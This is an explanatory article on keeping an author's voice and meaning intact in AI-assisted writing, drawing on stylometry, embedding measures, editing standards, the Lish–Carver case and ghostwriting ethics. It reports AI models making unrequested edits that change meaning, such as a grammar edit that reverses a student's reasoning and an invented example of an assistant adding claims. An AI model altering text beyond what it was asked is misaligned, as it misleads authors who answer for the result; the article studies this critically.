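# Preserving an author's voice and intent across long AI-assisted writing sessions

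## What voice and intent are, and how an assisted writing session works

An AI writing assistant is software built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or rewrite the text it receives. People use these assistants to correct grammar, reword sentences, rewrite drafts and turn notes into finished documents, often over dozens of exchanges about the same piece. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens in April, 41% of respondents used AI tools to help them write, although 18% did so only rarely.

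The finished text usually goes out under the author's name, so readers assume the style is the author's and hold them to its claims. During the session, the text can stop sounding like the author or stop saying what they mean, and either can happen without the other.

### Voice, intent, stance and fidelity

Voice is the set of recurring choices of words, sentences, tone and point of view that make a text recognisable as one person's. Intent is what the author wants the text to say and do, including its claims, emphasis and effect on readers. Stance is the position a text takes on a question and how firmly it takes it. Stance needs a separate term because a very small edit can change it.

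Fidelity is how far an assisted text keeps the author's voice and intent, apart from changes the author asked for. An assistant that makes a cover letter less chatty at the author's request is still faithful, even though the letter loses some of the author's voice. Fidelity therefore depends largely on how deep a change the author has agreed to, which editors call the level of edit.

Suppose a resident writes this to a local newspaper:

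> I've used the Mill Road library since I was six, and I don't think it should close. Not this year, anyway. Roof's bad, I know. But the council hasn't told us what it'd cost to fix, and till it does I can't see how anyone can vote to shut it.

An assistant told to polish the letter might return:

> As a patron of the Mill Road library since the age of six, I do not believe that it should close, at least not this year. The poor condition of the library roof is undeniable; however, the council has yet to provide residents with a repair estimate, and until it does so, a vote for closure remains difficult to justify.

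This version keeps every claim and the hedge about this year, but it no longer sounds like its author. If only the last three words of the original are changed, from "to shut it" to "to save it", the letter still sounds exactly like its author, down to the clipped "Roof's bad". But the request is now for councillors to hold off on rescuing the library, when the author wanted them to hold off on closing it.

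Voice and intent also overlap. The Transmitter's *Keeping it personal*, a column on scientific writing, discusses the sentence in which James Watson and Francis Crick pointed out what their structure for DNA implied. They wrote that it had "not escaped our notice" that the pairing they proposed "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism". Told to make this clearer and more direct, ChatGPT wrote that the structure "provides a clear mechanism". The column treats the change mainly as a loss of voice, but the stance changed too, because "possible" became "clear" and the understatement had conveyed how sure the two men were.

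Edits can damage an author's intent even when the request is narrow. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student concluded that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Asked to edit for grammar, the model Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but the reason it gave now supports the opposite conclusion.

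### Measuring voice

Nobody can measure voice directly. Stylometry measures writing style by counting features of a text, called markers. Some of the most useful are function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry little meaning and which writers choose mostly without noticing. Other markers include contractions, first-person pronouns and sentence length. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), a study of AI rewrites of personal stories, uses 13 markers, adding others such as comma frequency and variety of vocabulary, and treats voice for practical purposes as variation across them. Van Nuenen acknowledges that the markers are only stand-ins for voice and that it remains unclear which changes human readers notice.

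Counting three markers in each version of the library letter gives these figures:

| Marker | Original | Polished version | "Save" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions per 1,000 words | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 120 | 17 | 120 |
| Average words per sentence | 12.5 | 30 | 12.5 |

The polished version stands out at once. The "save" version, which reverses the author's demand, is indistinguishable from the original.

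To combine many markers into one number, researchers often use Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002 to identify the likely author of a disputed text. *More than Word Frequencies* (2012) describes it as the mean of the absolute differences (ignoring plus and minus signs) between two texts' standardised word frequencies, originally for the 150 most frequent words. To standardise a word's frequency in a text, researchers subtract its average frequency across a whole collection of texts and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how much that frequency typically varies from text to text. The result is called a z-score.

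This invented example compares how often three words appear per 1,000 words in an author's past essays and in a draft that an assistant has revised.

| Word | Collection average | Standard deviation | Past essays | Revised draft | z, essays | z, draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 50 | 55 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 | 34 | −1.0 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 | +1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

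The gaps add up to 4.8, and dividing by three gives a Delta of 1.6. If the author had written the draft alone and used the three words 52, 26 and 7 times per 1,000, Delta would be 0.3. The table also shows why the method standardises. The rates for "the" and "but" each changed by five uses per 1,000 words. Writers vary far less in their use of "but", so its change counts five times as much.

In attribution work, the candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applies this method to *Frankenstein* after removing pronouns from the word list, along with words that appear in too few of the texts, which tend to reflect the subject rather than the writer. Researchers choose how many words to compare, and *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the common range. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable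 Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) present a newer formula that matches or beats the original on novels and other literary texts in four languages. They also break each distance down word by word, which would help a writer see what an assistant keeps changing. In the invented case, "but" alone accounts for more than half the distance.

The main obstacle to using Delta on everyday writing is that the texts are too short. Van Nuenen notes that the usual recommendation for word-based attribution is 2,500 to 5,000 words, but the stories in that study averaged 244. A 50-word letter is far too short, because adding or removing one "but" changes the word's rate by about 20 per 1,000.

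Delta compares texts with each other. To measure how strongly an assistant shifts one marker across many texts, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the data's spread. Suppose 100 essays average 20 contractions per 1,000 words before revision and 14 after, with a standard deviation of 12 among essays. Then d is (14 − 20) ÷ 12, or −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of sign.

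"Spread" can mean two things here, and the choice can change d considerably. The calculation above used the variation among essays, pooled from the "before" and "after" groups. A paired calculation uses the variation in how much each essay changed. If the essays lost similar numbers of contractions, averaging six with a standard deviation of only 4, the same drop would give a d of −1.5. Van Nuenen uses the pooled form for function words, vocabulary and punctuation, and the paired form for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, so effect sizes in the two groups are not strictly comparable.

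### Measuring meaning

Word counts could not detect the change from "shut" to "save". To compare meaning, most large studies use semantic similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of two texts. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls such distances a proxy for similarity of meaning and adds that the kind of similarity a model captures depends entirely on its training.

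The proxy works well for topic but badly for small changes that reverse a claim. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which score as close neighbours. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding score 0.96 when they differ only in that one has "may" and the other "may very well". Negating one of them raises the score to 0.98.

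Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured the problem on 8,327 sets of three texts. Each set contained an original, a rewrite in another style with the same facts, and a near-copy with one change, such as beryllium in place of magnesium in a physics abstract. An ordinary embedding model gave the faithful rewrites an average similarity to the originals of 0.83 and the altered copies 0.99, and it ranked the altered copy closer in 99.58% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, with a small model and rewrites about five times as long as the originals, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

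Larger models also have trouble with stance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedding models on retrieving arguments for or against a given claim. Of the arguments the strongest model retrieved, 39.7% were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training on opposed pairs cut that to 2% on similar material, so the weakness is not inherent in the technique, but the ready-made models that most studies of AI writing use do have it.

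Van Nuenen used a small embedding model, MiniLM, to compare stories with their AI rewrites. The similarities were 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs, and van Nuenen concluded that the rewriting had changed form and not content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same model on student essays, found that AI revisions moved the texts much further than human revisions did, and concluded that meaning had changed. The scores alone don't establish either conclusion. Embeddings mix style and content in one space, so a large movement may be mostly a change of style, and a text can reverse its conclusion while moving only a little. Checking the conclusion itself gives better evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, where a second language model labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

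### What happens in a session

In an AI-assisted writing session, the chat application assembles one long text for every request, and the model generates a continuation. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the product's maker or a developer. The earlier turns follow, each with the user's message and the assistant's reply, and then the user's new message. The model's new reply becomes part of the text for the next request, which is why the model appears to remember the conversation.

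The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the reply it is producing. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory. Its size is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens, and by the company's rule of thumb 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. One article will not fill that, but a book manuscript with its source material and a few full redrafts might, because every old draft stays in the history. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so problems can start well before the limit. The model's manner may also shift over a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift.

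When a session nears the limit, the software has to remove something. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first, but compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, is now more common. On paid Claude plans this happens automatically for users who have code execution switched on, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and the product keeps the full history for reference. Developers can choose to keep recent turns word for word, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises them to write their own summarising instructions if the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

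A summary may drop one of the author's ground rules. Suppose the library campaigner wrote early on, "Leave my 'till' alone, and don't make me sound like a solicitor." A summary might reduce this to a preference for informal language, and the next revision could then be informal and still change "till" to "until". The author may also be unable to check what the summary kept. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that its compaction produces an encrypted item that people are not meant to read.

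An AI writing tool can carry out a requested change in two ways. It can regenerate the whole text, in which case any sentence may change, including those the author had already settled, or it can change one passage and leave the rest exactly as it was. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas*, which describes an earlier editing feature of ChatGPT, explains that the model was trained to make targeted edits when the user selected text and to favour rewriting otherwise. In the current version, described in OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, users can either select a passage and ask for changes or have the entire draft revised. So a writer who types "make the second paragraph shorter" without selecting anything should check the other paragraphs as well.

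### Three kinds of help

Assistants offer suggestions, revise drafts and write drafts from notes, often all in one session. In YouGov's survey, which let respondents pick several answers, 45% of those who use AI to write had used it to reword particular sentences, 38% to write parts of documents or messages, and 32% to revise whole ones. 14% had sent entire documents or messages written by AI without editing them.

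A suggestion is text that the assistant offers while the author is writing, such as the end of a half-typed sentence. The author can accept, change or ignore it. A suggestion doesn't overwrite anything, so any effect it has on intent comes while the author is still deciding what to say.

Revision starts from text that the author has supplied. Fidelity is easiest to check here because anyone can compare the revised version with the original, as with the library letter.

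When the assistant drafts from notes, it has no original draft by the author. It can learn the author's voice only from samples of earlier writing, if it has any, and notes rarely cover everything the author means. For example, the notes "Roof bad, no costing, don't vote to close yet" establish the letter's stance, but not whether the roof or the council should come first, or how angry to sound about either.

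## What editors and ghostwriters owe the author

Long before software could revise a draft or write from notes, editors and ghostwriters had to settle how far they may go in a text that carries someone else's name. Editors have written detailed rules, while ghostwriters rely more on private contracts and working habits. People still argue about whether ghostwriting is honest.

### What the editing standards require

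Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* lists what the association expects of a professional editor. It divides the work into four stages. Structural editing shapes organisation and content, stylistic editing works on paragraphs and sentences, copy editing corrects errors and inconsistencies, and proofreading is the last check after layout. These clauses bear most directly on fidelity, with the letter about the Mill Road library as the example:

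| Clause | What the editor must do | In the library letter |
|---|---|---|
| A2.5 | Stay within the agreed scope and keep the voice consistent, without altering the intended meaning | If the job is to correct spelling, leave "Roof's bad" alone |
| A13.1 | Make no change that alters the meaning or introduces an error | Never turn "shut it" into "save it" |
| C1 | Change only what is required to improve a passage | Leave a clear sentence as it stands |
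| C3.1 | Keep voice, tone and point of view in line with the author's goals | Let the author sound like a neighbour if that is how they hope to persuade the council |
| A1.3 | Avoid undoing the work of earlier editors | If an earlier editor restored "till", keep it |
| A5.8 | Control versions and check that approved material has not changed by accident | Compare the final letter with the version the author approved |
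| A12.1, A12.4 | Show edits by an agreed method, explain them and ask about unclear meaning | Use tracked changes, and ask before touching the hedge "Not this year, anyway" |
| D2.1 | Create or follow a style sheet | Record "till, not until" |

The strictest rules protect the author's meaning. Two clauses forbid changing it, and neither makes an exception for heavier edits. Claude Haiku's grammar edit of the essay on self-driving cars would have broken both, because it reversed the student's reason.

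The standards protect voice more loosely, because a consistent voice need not be the author's. The polished library letter ("As a patron of the Mill Road library since the age of six") is consistent. C1 is the better argument against it, since the original was already clear. Some clauses even weaken the protection. C3.3 suggests replacing negative constructions with affirmative ones, which would turn "I don't think it should close" into "I think it should stay open", a firmer commitment than the author made. An editor has to read C3.3 together with C1 and C3.1, and one who used the standards as a checklist of improvements could badly damage the text.

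The Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd, 2024) sets similar standards for Australia and New Zealand. Under "Voice and tone", it says editors should change only what is necessary to establish and preserve consistency. It describes voice mainly as language that suits the material and audience, which is closer to level of formality than to one person's recurring choices. But it also accepts that authors may choose to depart from conventions of grammar and punctuation, and it asks editors to track the source of changes in successive drafts.

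In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) can discipline members who ignore its code. Under CIEP's *Membership Codes* (2024), editors should respect authors' moral rights, which in British law include the right to object to distorting treatment of their work. Editors should do their best not to intervene more than is reasonable for the agreed edit. They should also copy and rename the client's original files before editing, to preserve the original text.

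*The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a standard textbook by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz, advises copyeditors to fix what is wrong or confusing "without attempting to impose their stylistic preferences or prejudices on the author" (quoted in Goforth, 2020, *Academic book publishing*). *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American publishers follow, gave similar advice in its 15th edition, part of which is reproduced in the blog post *From the Chicago Manual of Style* (2009): "An author's own style should be respected, whether flamboyant or pedestrian." By this standard, an editor should not replace an author's prose just because it is dull.

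Editors can find it hard to tell an author's preference from a mistake. One editor asked *The Chicago Manual of Style* whether to change "theatre" to "theater" in a book on *King Lear* that was supposed to follow American style. The manual's editors advised against overriding an author who consistently uses an equally acceptable variant, but said the editor could impose a preference if the author was inconsistent. Consistency works well as a general test, because a spelling that appears forty times is probably a choice, while one that appears once may be a slip.

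### Levels of edit

How much an editor may change depends on what the author or publisher has agreed to. In the 1970s, technical editors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave each manuscript a level number, so the author, the manager and the editor all knew what work to expect. *Controlled flexibility in technical editing* (Buehler, 1977) describes the five levels and the nine types of edit they were built from, including checks on format, language and the coherence of the content.

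Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide* uses three levels of copyediting: light, medium and heavy. Suppose the library campaigner writes this for a newsletter in 2026:

> The library opened in 1931 and its been full every Saturday since. Us volunteers run the toddler mornings, the homework club and we teach pensioners to use email. Last year we had it's 90th birthday party and there was people queuing down Mill Road. In my own opinion I think the council counts the books that go out, it should count the people who come in.

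A light edit corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation. It does not smooth transitions or make the items in a list match.

> The library opened in 1931 and it's been full every Saturday since. Us volunteers run the toddler mornings, the homework club and we teach pensioners to use email. Last year we had its 90th birthday party and there were people queuing down Mill Road. In my own opinion I think the council counts the books that go out. It should count the people who come in.

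The editor has made four corrections and has two questions. A library that opened in 1931 turned 90 in 2021, so either "last year" or one of the numbers looks wrong. Standard grammar would be "We volunteers", but the author may want "Us". Suppose the author replies that the party was in 2021 and that "Us" should stay.

In a medium edit, the editor also makes the items in the list parallel, as in "Us volunteers run the toddler mornings, the homework club and the email lessons for pensioners." The editor flags doubtful statements too, and might ask whether the library really has been full every Saturday since 1931, because a councillor could challenge that.

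In a heavy edit, the editor can cut wordiness and move sentences:

> The library opened in 1931 and it's been full every Saturday since. In 2021 people queued down Mill Road for its 90th birthday party. Us volunteers run the toddler mornings, the homework club and the email lessons for pensioners. I think the council counts book loans when it should be counting the people who come in.

The editor shortened "In my own opinion I think" to "I think" because the two phrases do the same job. Cutting both would have been more concise, but it would have turned the author's opinion about how the council measures the library into a statement of fact. The editor might also propose adding a figure for visitor numbers, marked as a suggestion.

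Even after a heavy edit, nearly all the words are the author's. A rewrite might begin like this:

> For more than ninety years, the Mill Road library has been the beating heart of our community.

Editors Canada defines rewriting as writing new material based on supplied content, and lists it as related work outside its standards. CIEP limits its second level of copyediting to rephrasing, but its third level allows rewriting if the publisher has agreed this with the author. At that level, the author is mainly a source of information and may not be an experienced writer. IPEd also includes some rewriting to change how material is presented, such as turning dialogue into narrative. So a helper may rewrite someone's text, but needs more permission than a request to edit it.

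### Queries and the style sheet

A query is a question an editor asks the author instead of making a silent change. Without queries, an editor who cannot tell what a sentence means has to leave it unclear or guess, which is risky even for a good editor. Having *The Copyeditor's Handbook* edited showed Einsohn, its author, how easily an editor can misread an author's meaning, according to notes on a talk by Einsohn in Markowitz (2000), *Amy Einsohn and the Making of The Copyeditor's Handbook*. It also showed that queries take authors a lot of time and often turn out not to matter much.

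Editors therefore have to ration their queries. Editors Canada leaves it to the editor's judgement when to ask and when to settle a problem alone. CIEP wants major queries straight away and minor ones in batches. What editors may do about doubtful claims also depends on the level of edit. *Olvasószerkesztés szintjei*, from Hungary's national library (OSZK), gives a Hungarian version of the *Handbook*'s table of levels. In that table, the editor only points out claims that seem wrong in a light edit, checks them against sources in a medium edit, and checks and corrects them in a heavy edit.

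A good query takes little effort to answer. If the editor writes "1931?" in the margin, the author has to work out what the problem is. The editor could instead write, "The library opened in 1931, so its 90th birthday was in 2021. Change 'Last year' to 'In 2021'?" This gives the reason and a solution, and the author can reply with one word. The *Editorial Comment Policy* of punctum books, written for the publisher's own editors, likewise asks for a brief reason and warns editors not to assume that the author will make the change.

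The answers go on the style sheet, a running record of the author's choices. As Goforth explains, it keeps the copyeditor consistent and shows the author what the editor has decided. A proofreader then follows it and adds to it. For the library campaigner it might read:

- till, not until
- Us volunteers (author confirmed)
- contractions throughout
- "the council" takes a singular verb
- no semicolons

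Most style sheets deal mainly with spelling, capitals, numbers and the like, but Editors Canada includes vernacular usages among its examples, so "till" and "Us volunteers" belong on the style sheet too. A style sheet is much less useful for protecting intent, because an editor could follow every line of this one and still produce a newsletter in favour of closing the library. The author's intent belongs in the brief, the instructions an editor receives at the start. CIEP expects the brief to cover the level of edit, the readership and any specific requests from the author.

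### The editor's other obligations

Editors serve other people as well as the author. Editors Canada asks them to balance the client's interests with the readers', and IPEd adds the publisher's. The client is often a publishing house, and under CIEP's code the editor acts as the client's representative. The publisher should have agreed the level of edit with the author beforehand, but it can decide that the editor will have no direct contact with the author. The author's protection then depends on how carefully the publisher wrote the brief and passed on the queries.

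Editors also have duties to readers, and these can override the author's wishes. An editor does not owe an author help in deliberately misleading readers. Editors Canada expects editors to make sure a text is not false or misleading, and to remove, amend or flag biased and offensive material.

SFWA, an American association of science fiction and fantasy writers, tells members in *A Writer's Guide to Understanding the Copyeditor* that copyeditors should not rewrite sentences merely because they prefer them another way. If the author or the publisher's editor objects to a change, the publisher reverses it. Authors usually get a chance to object before publication, but not always, since the guide says only that they "often" see the edited manuscript.

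Deadlines can also keep editors from consulting the author. In *How the Sausage Gets Made* (Sta. Rosa, 2026), a publishing intern at Elon University in North Carolina describes editing blog posts a couple of days before release, with little time to email the authors. When a point needs clarifying, the intern sometimes writes new material based on the rest of the piece and its cited sources. Sta. Rosa calls this "a tricky spot to be in" and tries to keep to the author's message and voice, but even a conscientious editor can end up adding to someone's text without asking. The standards describe what editors should do but are not evidence of how often they do it.

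### Gordon Lish and Raymond Carver

One of the best-documented disputes over editing concerns *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*, the 1981 story collection that made the American writer Raymond Carver famous. Critics admired its bare, abrupt style, much of which came from Carver's editor, Gordon Lish.

Carver had good reason to trust Lish, who had published his stories in *Esquire* and helped shape his first collection. In a 1970 letter that appears in Biblioklept's *What's the Matter, Don't You Love Me Anymore?* (2011), Carver thanked Lish for a "superb assist" on his stories. Carver delivered the manuscript of the new book in May 1980. According to Zouch Magazine's *Editorial License*, Lish asked to tighten the whole collection, and Carver told him he could mark up the stories "if you can make them better".

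*My Words, Your Words* (Dublin Review of Books, 2011), which draws on Carol Sklenicka's biography of Carver, gives the fullest account of what followed. Lish sent back an edited version with a new title. Carver accepted it and signed the publishing contract before seeing the final typescript. Then a second version arrived, with changes that amazed him. He stayed up all night comparing the two and on 8 July wrote Lish a long letter. He thought the first version was better, if Lish carried over some things from the second. He said his sanity was at stake and asked, "Please do the necessary things to stop production of this book."

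Lish went ahead, and the published book was less than half the length of Carver's manuscript. He cut eight of the 17 stories by at least half, and two of them by 78%. He also retitled 10 stories and, as Giles Harvey noted in The New York Review of Books in 2010, rewrote the endings of 14.

Lish's new endings changed how Carver's stories portrayed people. In "A Small, Good Thing", a car hits a boy on his birthday, and a baker torments the parents with phone calls about a cake they never collected. After the boy dies, the parents go to the bakery at midnight to confront the baker, who apologises and gives them warm bread, and the three talk until morning. Lish's version, "The Bath", ends at one of the phone calls, without revealing whether the boy lives. In Carver's version of "One More Thing", a drunken husband whose wife has ordered him out tells his family that he loves them. In Lish's version,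 he says he wants to say one more thing but can't think what it could be.

Critics disagree on the separate question of whether Lish improved the stories. Harvey found Carver's versions sentimental and "about half as interesting", and Lish's ending to "One More Thing" seems clearly sharper than Carver's. The novelist Stephen King preferred "A Small, Good Thing" because it had heart. The journalist D. T. Max, who examined the manuscripts for *The New York Times* in 1998, thought most of the changes were for the better. But he also accused Lish of "redirecting Carver's vision in the service of his own fictional goals", in a passage quoted in The Smart Set's *Will You Please Stop Editing, Please?*.

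Carver's own wishes are hard to determine. Within days of the July letter, he wrote again to say he was "honored and grateful" for Lish's attention, and he later wrote that he was thrilled about the book. He asked Lish to restore particular details, but Lish seems to have restored few. Lish had been his friend and champion for years and controlled access to publication, so Carver may not have changed his mind freely. For his next book, *Cathedral*, Carver insisted on a light edit, and he published "A Small, Good Thing" there at full length. But for the selected stories published in 1988, the year he died, he chose three of his own versions from the disputed collection and eight of Lish's.

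Carver's widow, the poet Tess Gallagher, wanted readers to see the stories as he wrote them. Texas Public Radio's *Rights Battle Brews over Un-Edited Carver Stories* (2008) reported on the campaign, and the full manuscript appeared in 2009 as *Beginners*. It showed that Carver had written more generous versions of the stories before Lish cut them. Critics had believed that he began as a bleak minimalist and grew more generous with *Cathedral* in 1983, because they had mistaken his editor's voice for his own.

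By today's standards, the worst failures were in the process. Carver had agreed to an edit, but he and Lish had never settled how much Lish could change. The second version changed far more than the first, and Carver had to work out the differences himself. He objected, but the changes stayed. His broad permission to improve the stories does not excuse this, because he gave it before he knew what Lish intended.

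### How ghostwriters learn a voice

Lish also ghostwrote a 1976 novel for Jim Garrison, according to the Dublin Review of Books. A ghostwriter's job is to supply prose that someone else will publish or deliver under their own name. The named author has often written nothing yet, so the ghostwriter has to learn the author's voice in other ways.

In classical Athens, litigants had to speak for themselves in court, and many paid a ghostwriter such as Lysias for a speech to memorise. Lysias was famous for fitting the words to the client, so that a farmer's speech sounded like something a farmer would say.

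Modern ghostwriters of memoirs usually start with long recorded interviews. The transcripts preserve favourite expressions, jokes and the order in which a person tells a story. Letters, speeches and articles show how the person writes, which may be quite different from how they talk. Most people's speech is repetitive and hard to follow on the page, so the ghostwriter has to decide which habits make the person recognisable and which only get in the reader's way. The ghostwriter then often drafts a sample chapter and asks the client to mark whatever sounds wrong.

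Sometimes the interviews fail, as they did for Tony Schwartz, who wrote *The Art of the Deal* (1987) with Donald Trump. Schwartz told Jane Mayer for a 2016 *New Yorker* article, *Donald Trump's Ghostwriter Tells All*, that Trump had little patience for questions about his past, so he listened in on Trump's business calls instead. The calls gave Schwartz plenty of Trump's talk, but he largely invented the book's reflective narrator. By Schwartz's account, Trump returned the manuscript with only a few changes, though Trump told Mayer that he had written the book himself.

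J. R. Moehringer, who ghostwrote Prince Harry's memoir *Spare*, described a closer collaboration in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *Notes from Prince Harry's Ghostwriter*. The two argued for months about a scene from a military exercise in which mock captors insulted Harry's late mother. Harry wanted to include his clever reply, partly because people had always doubted his intelligence. Moehringer thought it weakened the scene and kept taking it out, and Harry eventually agreed. Like Lish, Moehringer argued for a more effective ending against the author's wishes, but Harry knew exactly what was at issue and could have insisted on keeping the reply.

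That final say is normally part of the contract. A typical ghostwriting agreement covers who approves the manuscript, who owns it, whether the ghostwriter gets any credit and what must stay confidential. The named author approves the text and then answers for it in public, including to reporters if a memoir gets something wrong. The ghostwriter still has a duty to check facts, since a client may misremember or want to settle scores, but few readers will ever know whether the ghostwriter checked them.

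The less closely an author reads a draft, the less their approval means. Prince Harry and Donald Trump both approved their ghostwritten books, but Harry fought over a single line, while Trump, if his ghostwriter Tony Schwartz is right, made almost no changes to the voice Schwartz had invented for him.

### The dispute over ghostwriting

Ernest Bormann, a speech scholar at the University of Minnesota, made the classic case against ghostwriting in *Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches*, a 1961 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Speech*. Bormann argued that audiences use a speech to judge the speaker's mind and character as well as the proposals in it. If the speech displays wit or learning that belongs to a hired writer, they will misjudge the speaker, and the speech is a deception even if every factual claim in it is true. Bormann objected to this false impression of the speaker, so the argument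 does not condemn every kind of help. For example, an assistant who looks up figures for a speech does not make the speaker seem like a different person.

Ghostwriting can deceive people even though most know that presidents and chief executives employ speechwriters. A listener who hears a polished line in a state address is unlikely to assume that the president thought of it, but readers can know about a practice in general and not remember it while reading. The novelist Don DeLillo made a similar point about Carver in a letter to Lish, quoted by the Dublin Review of Books. He thought that even if people learned how much Lish had contributed, they would immediately forget it, because it made the stories too complicated to read. Also, few readers expect a ghostwriter behind a love letter or a personal essay.

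Another defence is practical need. A head of government may give several speeches in a week and has more important work than writing them all. This justifies getting help but not hiding it, and it doesn't apply to someone who hires a ghostwriter just to seem more eloquent.

The best reply to Bormann's objection is that speakers make the words their own by adopting them. A minister who reads out a promise has made that promise, whoever drafted it, and voters can hold the minister to it. Without this, nobody would be responsible for what a ghostwritten speech said, and ghostwriting would be intolerable. But adoption works better for intent than for voice, which was Bormann's main concern. Speakers can sincerely commit to a claim that someone else worded, but approving a ghostwriter's joke doesn't make them witty.

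Later writers continued to argue both sides. Franklyn Haiman, a scholar of communication and free speech, criticized ghostwriting again in 1984 in *Ghostwriting and the Cult of Leadership*, arguing that it helps leaders seem more capable than they are. Richard Johannesen, in the textbook *Ethics in Human Communication*, looked for a test that would neither condemn nor excuse every case. He asked whether the audience knows about the ghostwriter, whether the speaker is using one to fake personal qualities, and whether the speaker's job makes the help necessary. He also asked how far the speaker takes part in the writing and whether the speaker accepts responsibility for the result.

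These questions distinguish cases that a blanket rule would treat alike. A mayor who outlines a budget speech, corrects two drafts and defends the figures afterwards does well on nearly all of them. *The Art of the Deal* is a harder case. Schwartz's name was on the cover, so readers could know that Trump had help. But Schwartz came to regret making Trump seem more appealing than he was, which is almost exactly the harm Bormann described.

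Some fields have stricter rules, usually where the text is evidence about the person who signs it. Examiners read a thesis to find out what the student can do, so IPEd expects editors to know how far they may edit one. A related concern arose in medical publishing after drug companies paid hidden writers to prepare articles that appeared under academics' names. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to contribute substantially to the research, help draft or critically revise the article, approve the final version and accept responsibility for the work. Someone who only helps with the writing does not qualify as an author, but the article should acknowledge the help. Under these rules, an author must do more than approve a text and answer for it, which is all a politician has to do with a speech.

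### Where the two trades differ

Editors and ghostwriters must make sure the text conveys what the named author means, and must give the author a real chance to read it and reject it. They also owe the author confidentiality, and may have to tell the author that a claim is wrong or that a favourite passage does not work.

Editors and ghostwriters differ mainly in the text they start with. An editor has the author's own draft, so the editor can mark each change and the author can reverse it. Sentences stay as the author wrote them unless the editor has a good reason to change them. A ghostwriter working from interviews has no draft to start from and must choose every word, including words for things the client never quite said. With no earlier text to track changes against, the client can compare the first draft only with their memory of what they said and their sense of how they sound, and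 a fluent draft can easily override both.

Faithfulness to an author's voice requires different things of an editor and a ghostwriter. An editor can preserve a voice without being able to imitate it, by leaving most of the text alone. A ghostwriter has to produce new sentences that the author might have written, and may succeed so well that the author later remembers writing them. Many jobs fall between the two. Lish began as Carver's editor and ended up writing his endings, though no one had agreed to the change of role. An AI assistant can go from editing to ghostwriting in a single reply, when a writer asks it to fix a paragraph and it returns a new one.

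## What fidelity should mean for an AI assistant

Because an assistant can easily switch roles, its duties should depend on the kind of help it is giving. A reasonable standard would require it to keep to the scope the author asked for, change only what that scope requires, keep the meaning, show its changes, ask when the author's intent is unclear, and judge the result against the author's own text. Anyone who has the request, the original and the result can check whether the assistant met most of these duties.

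### Checking a result against the request

Suppose the library campaigner asks an assistant to correct the spelling and punctuation here, and nothing else:

> The councils own figures show 41,000 visits last year, which is hardly a dying libary. I'd call it the busiest room in town.

The assistant returns:

> The council's own figures show more than 41,000 visits to the library last year. It is hardly dying, and is arguably the busiest room in town.

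A checker would find four differences. The author asked for two of them, "council's" and "library", but not for the other two, which both change the meaning. "More than" adds a claim the figures may not support, and "It is arguably" turns a cheerful personal opinion into a cautious general one.

The checker has to count missed corrections as well as unrequested changes, because an assistant that returned the draft untouched would have made no unrequested changes. Broader requests leave more to judgement. If the author had asked for a livelier paragraph, two careful checkers might disagree about whether a new phrase was livelier, but they should still agree that "41,000" and "more than 41,000" mean different things.

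The checker should compare each revision with the last text the author wrote or deliberately approved. If it compares each revision only with the one before it, the assistant's wording gradually becomes the reference.

Most of the six duties come from editing. Ghostwriting contributes the interview and the use of writing samples. The duties apply differently to each kind of help:

| Duty | Source | Suggestions | Revision | Drafting from notes |
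|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the scope | Editing | Finish the sentence, not the argument | Work at the agreed level of edit | Cover what the notes cover |
| Change only what the scope requires | Editing | Leave existing words alone | Have a reason in the request for every change | Keep the author's phrases where they work |
| Keep the meaning | Both | Offer no stance the author hasn't taken | Keep each claim as firm as it was | Add no claim that the notes don't support |
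| Show the changes | Editing | Keep the suggestion visibly separate until the author accepts it | Mark every change | Mark whatever the assistant supplied |
| Ask when intent is unclear | Both | Usually offer nothing instead | Ask if two readings need different edits | Ask before drafting |
| Judge against the author's own text | Both | The sentences so far | The original draft | The notes and earlier writing |

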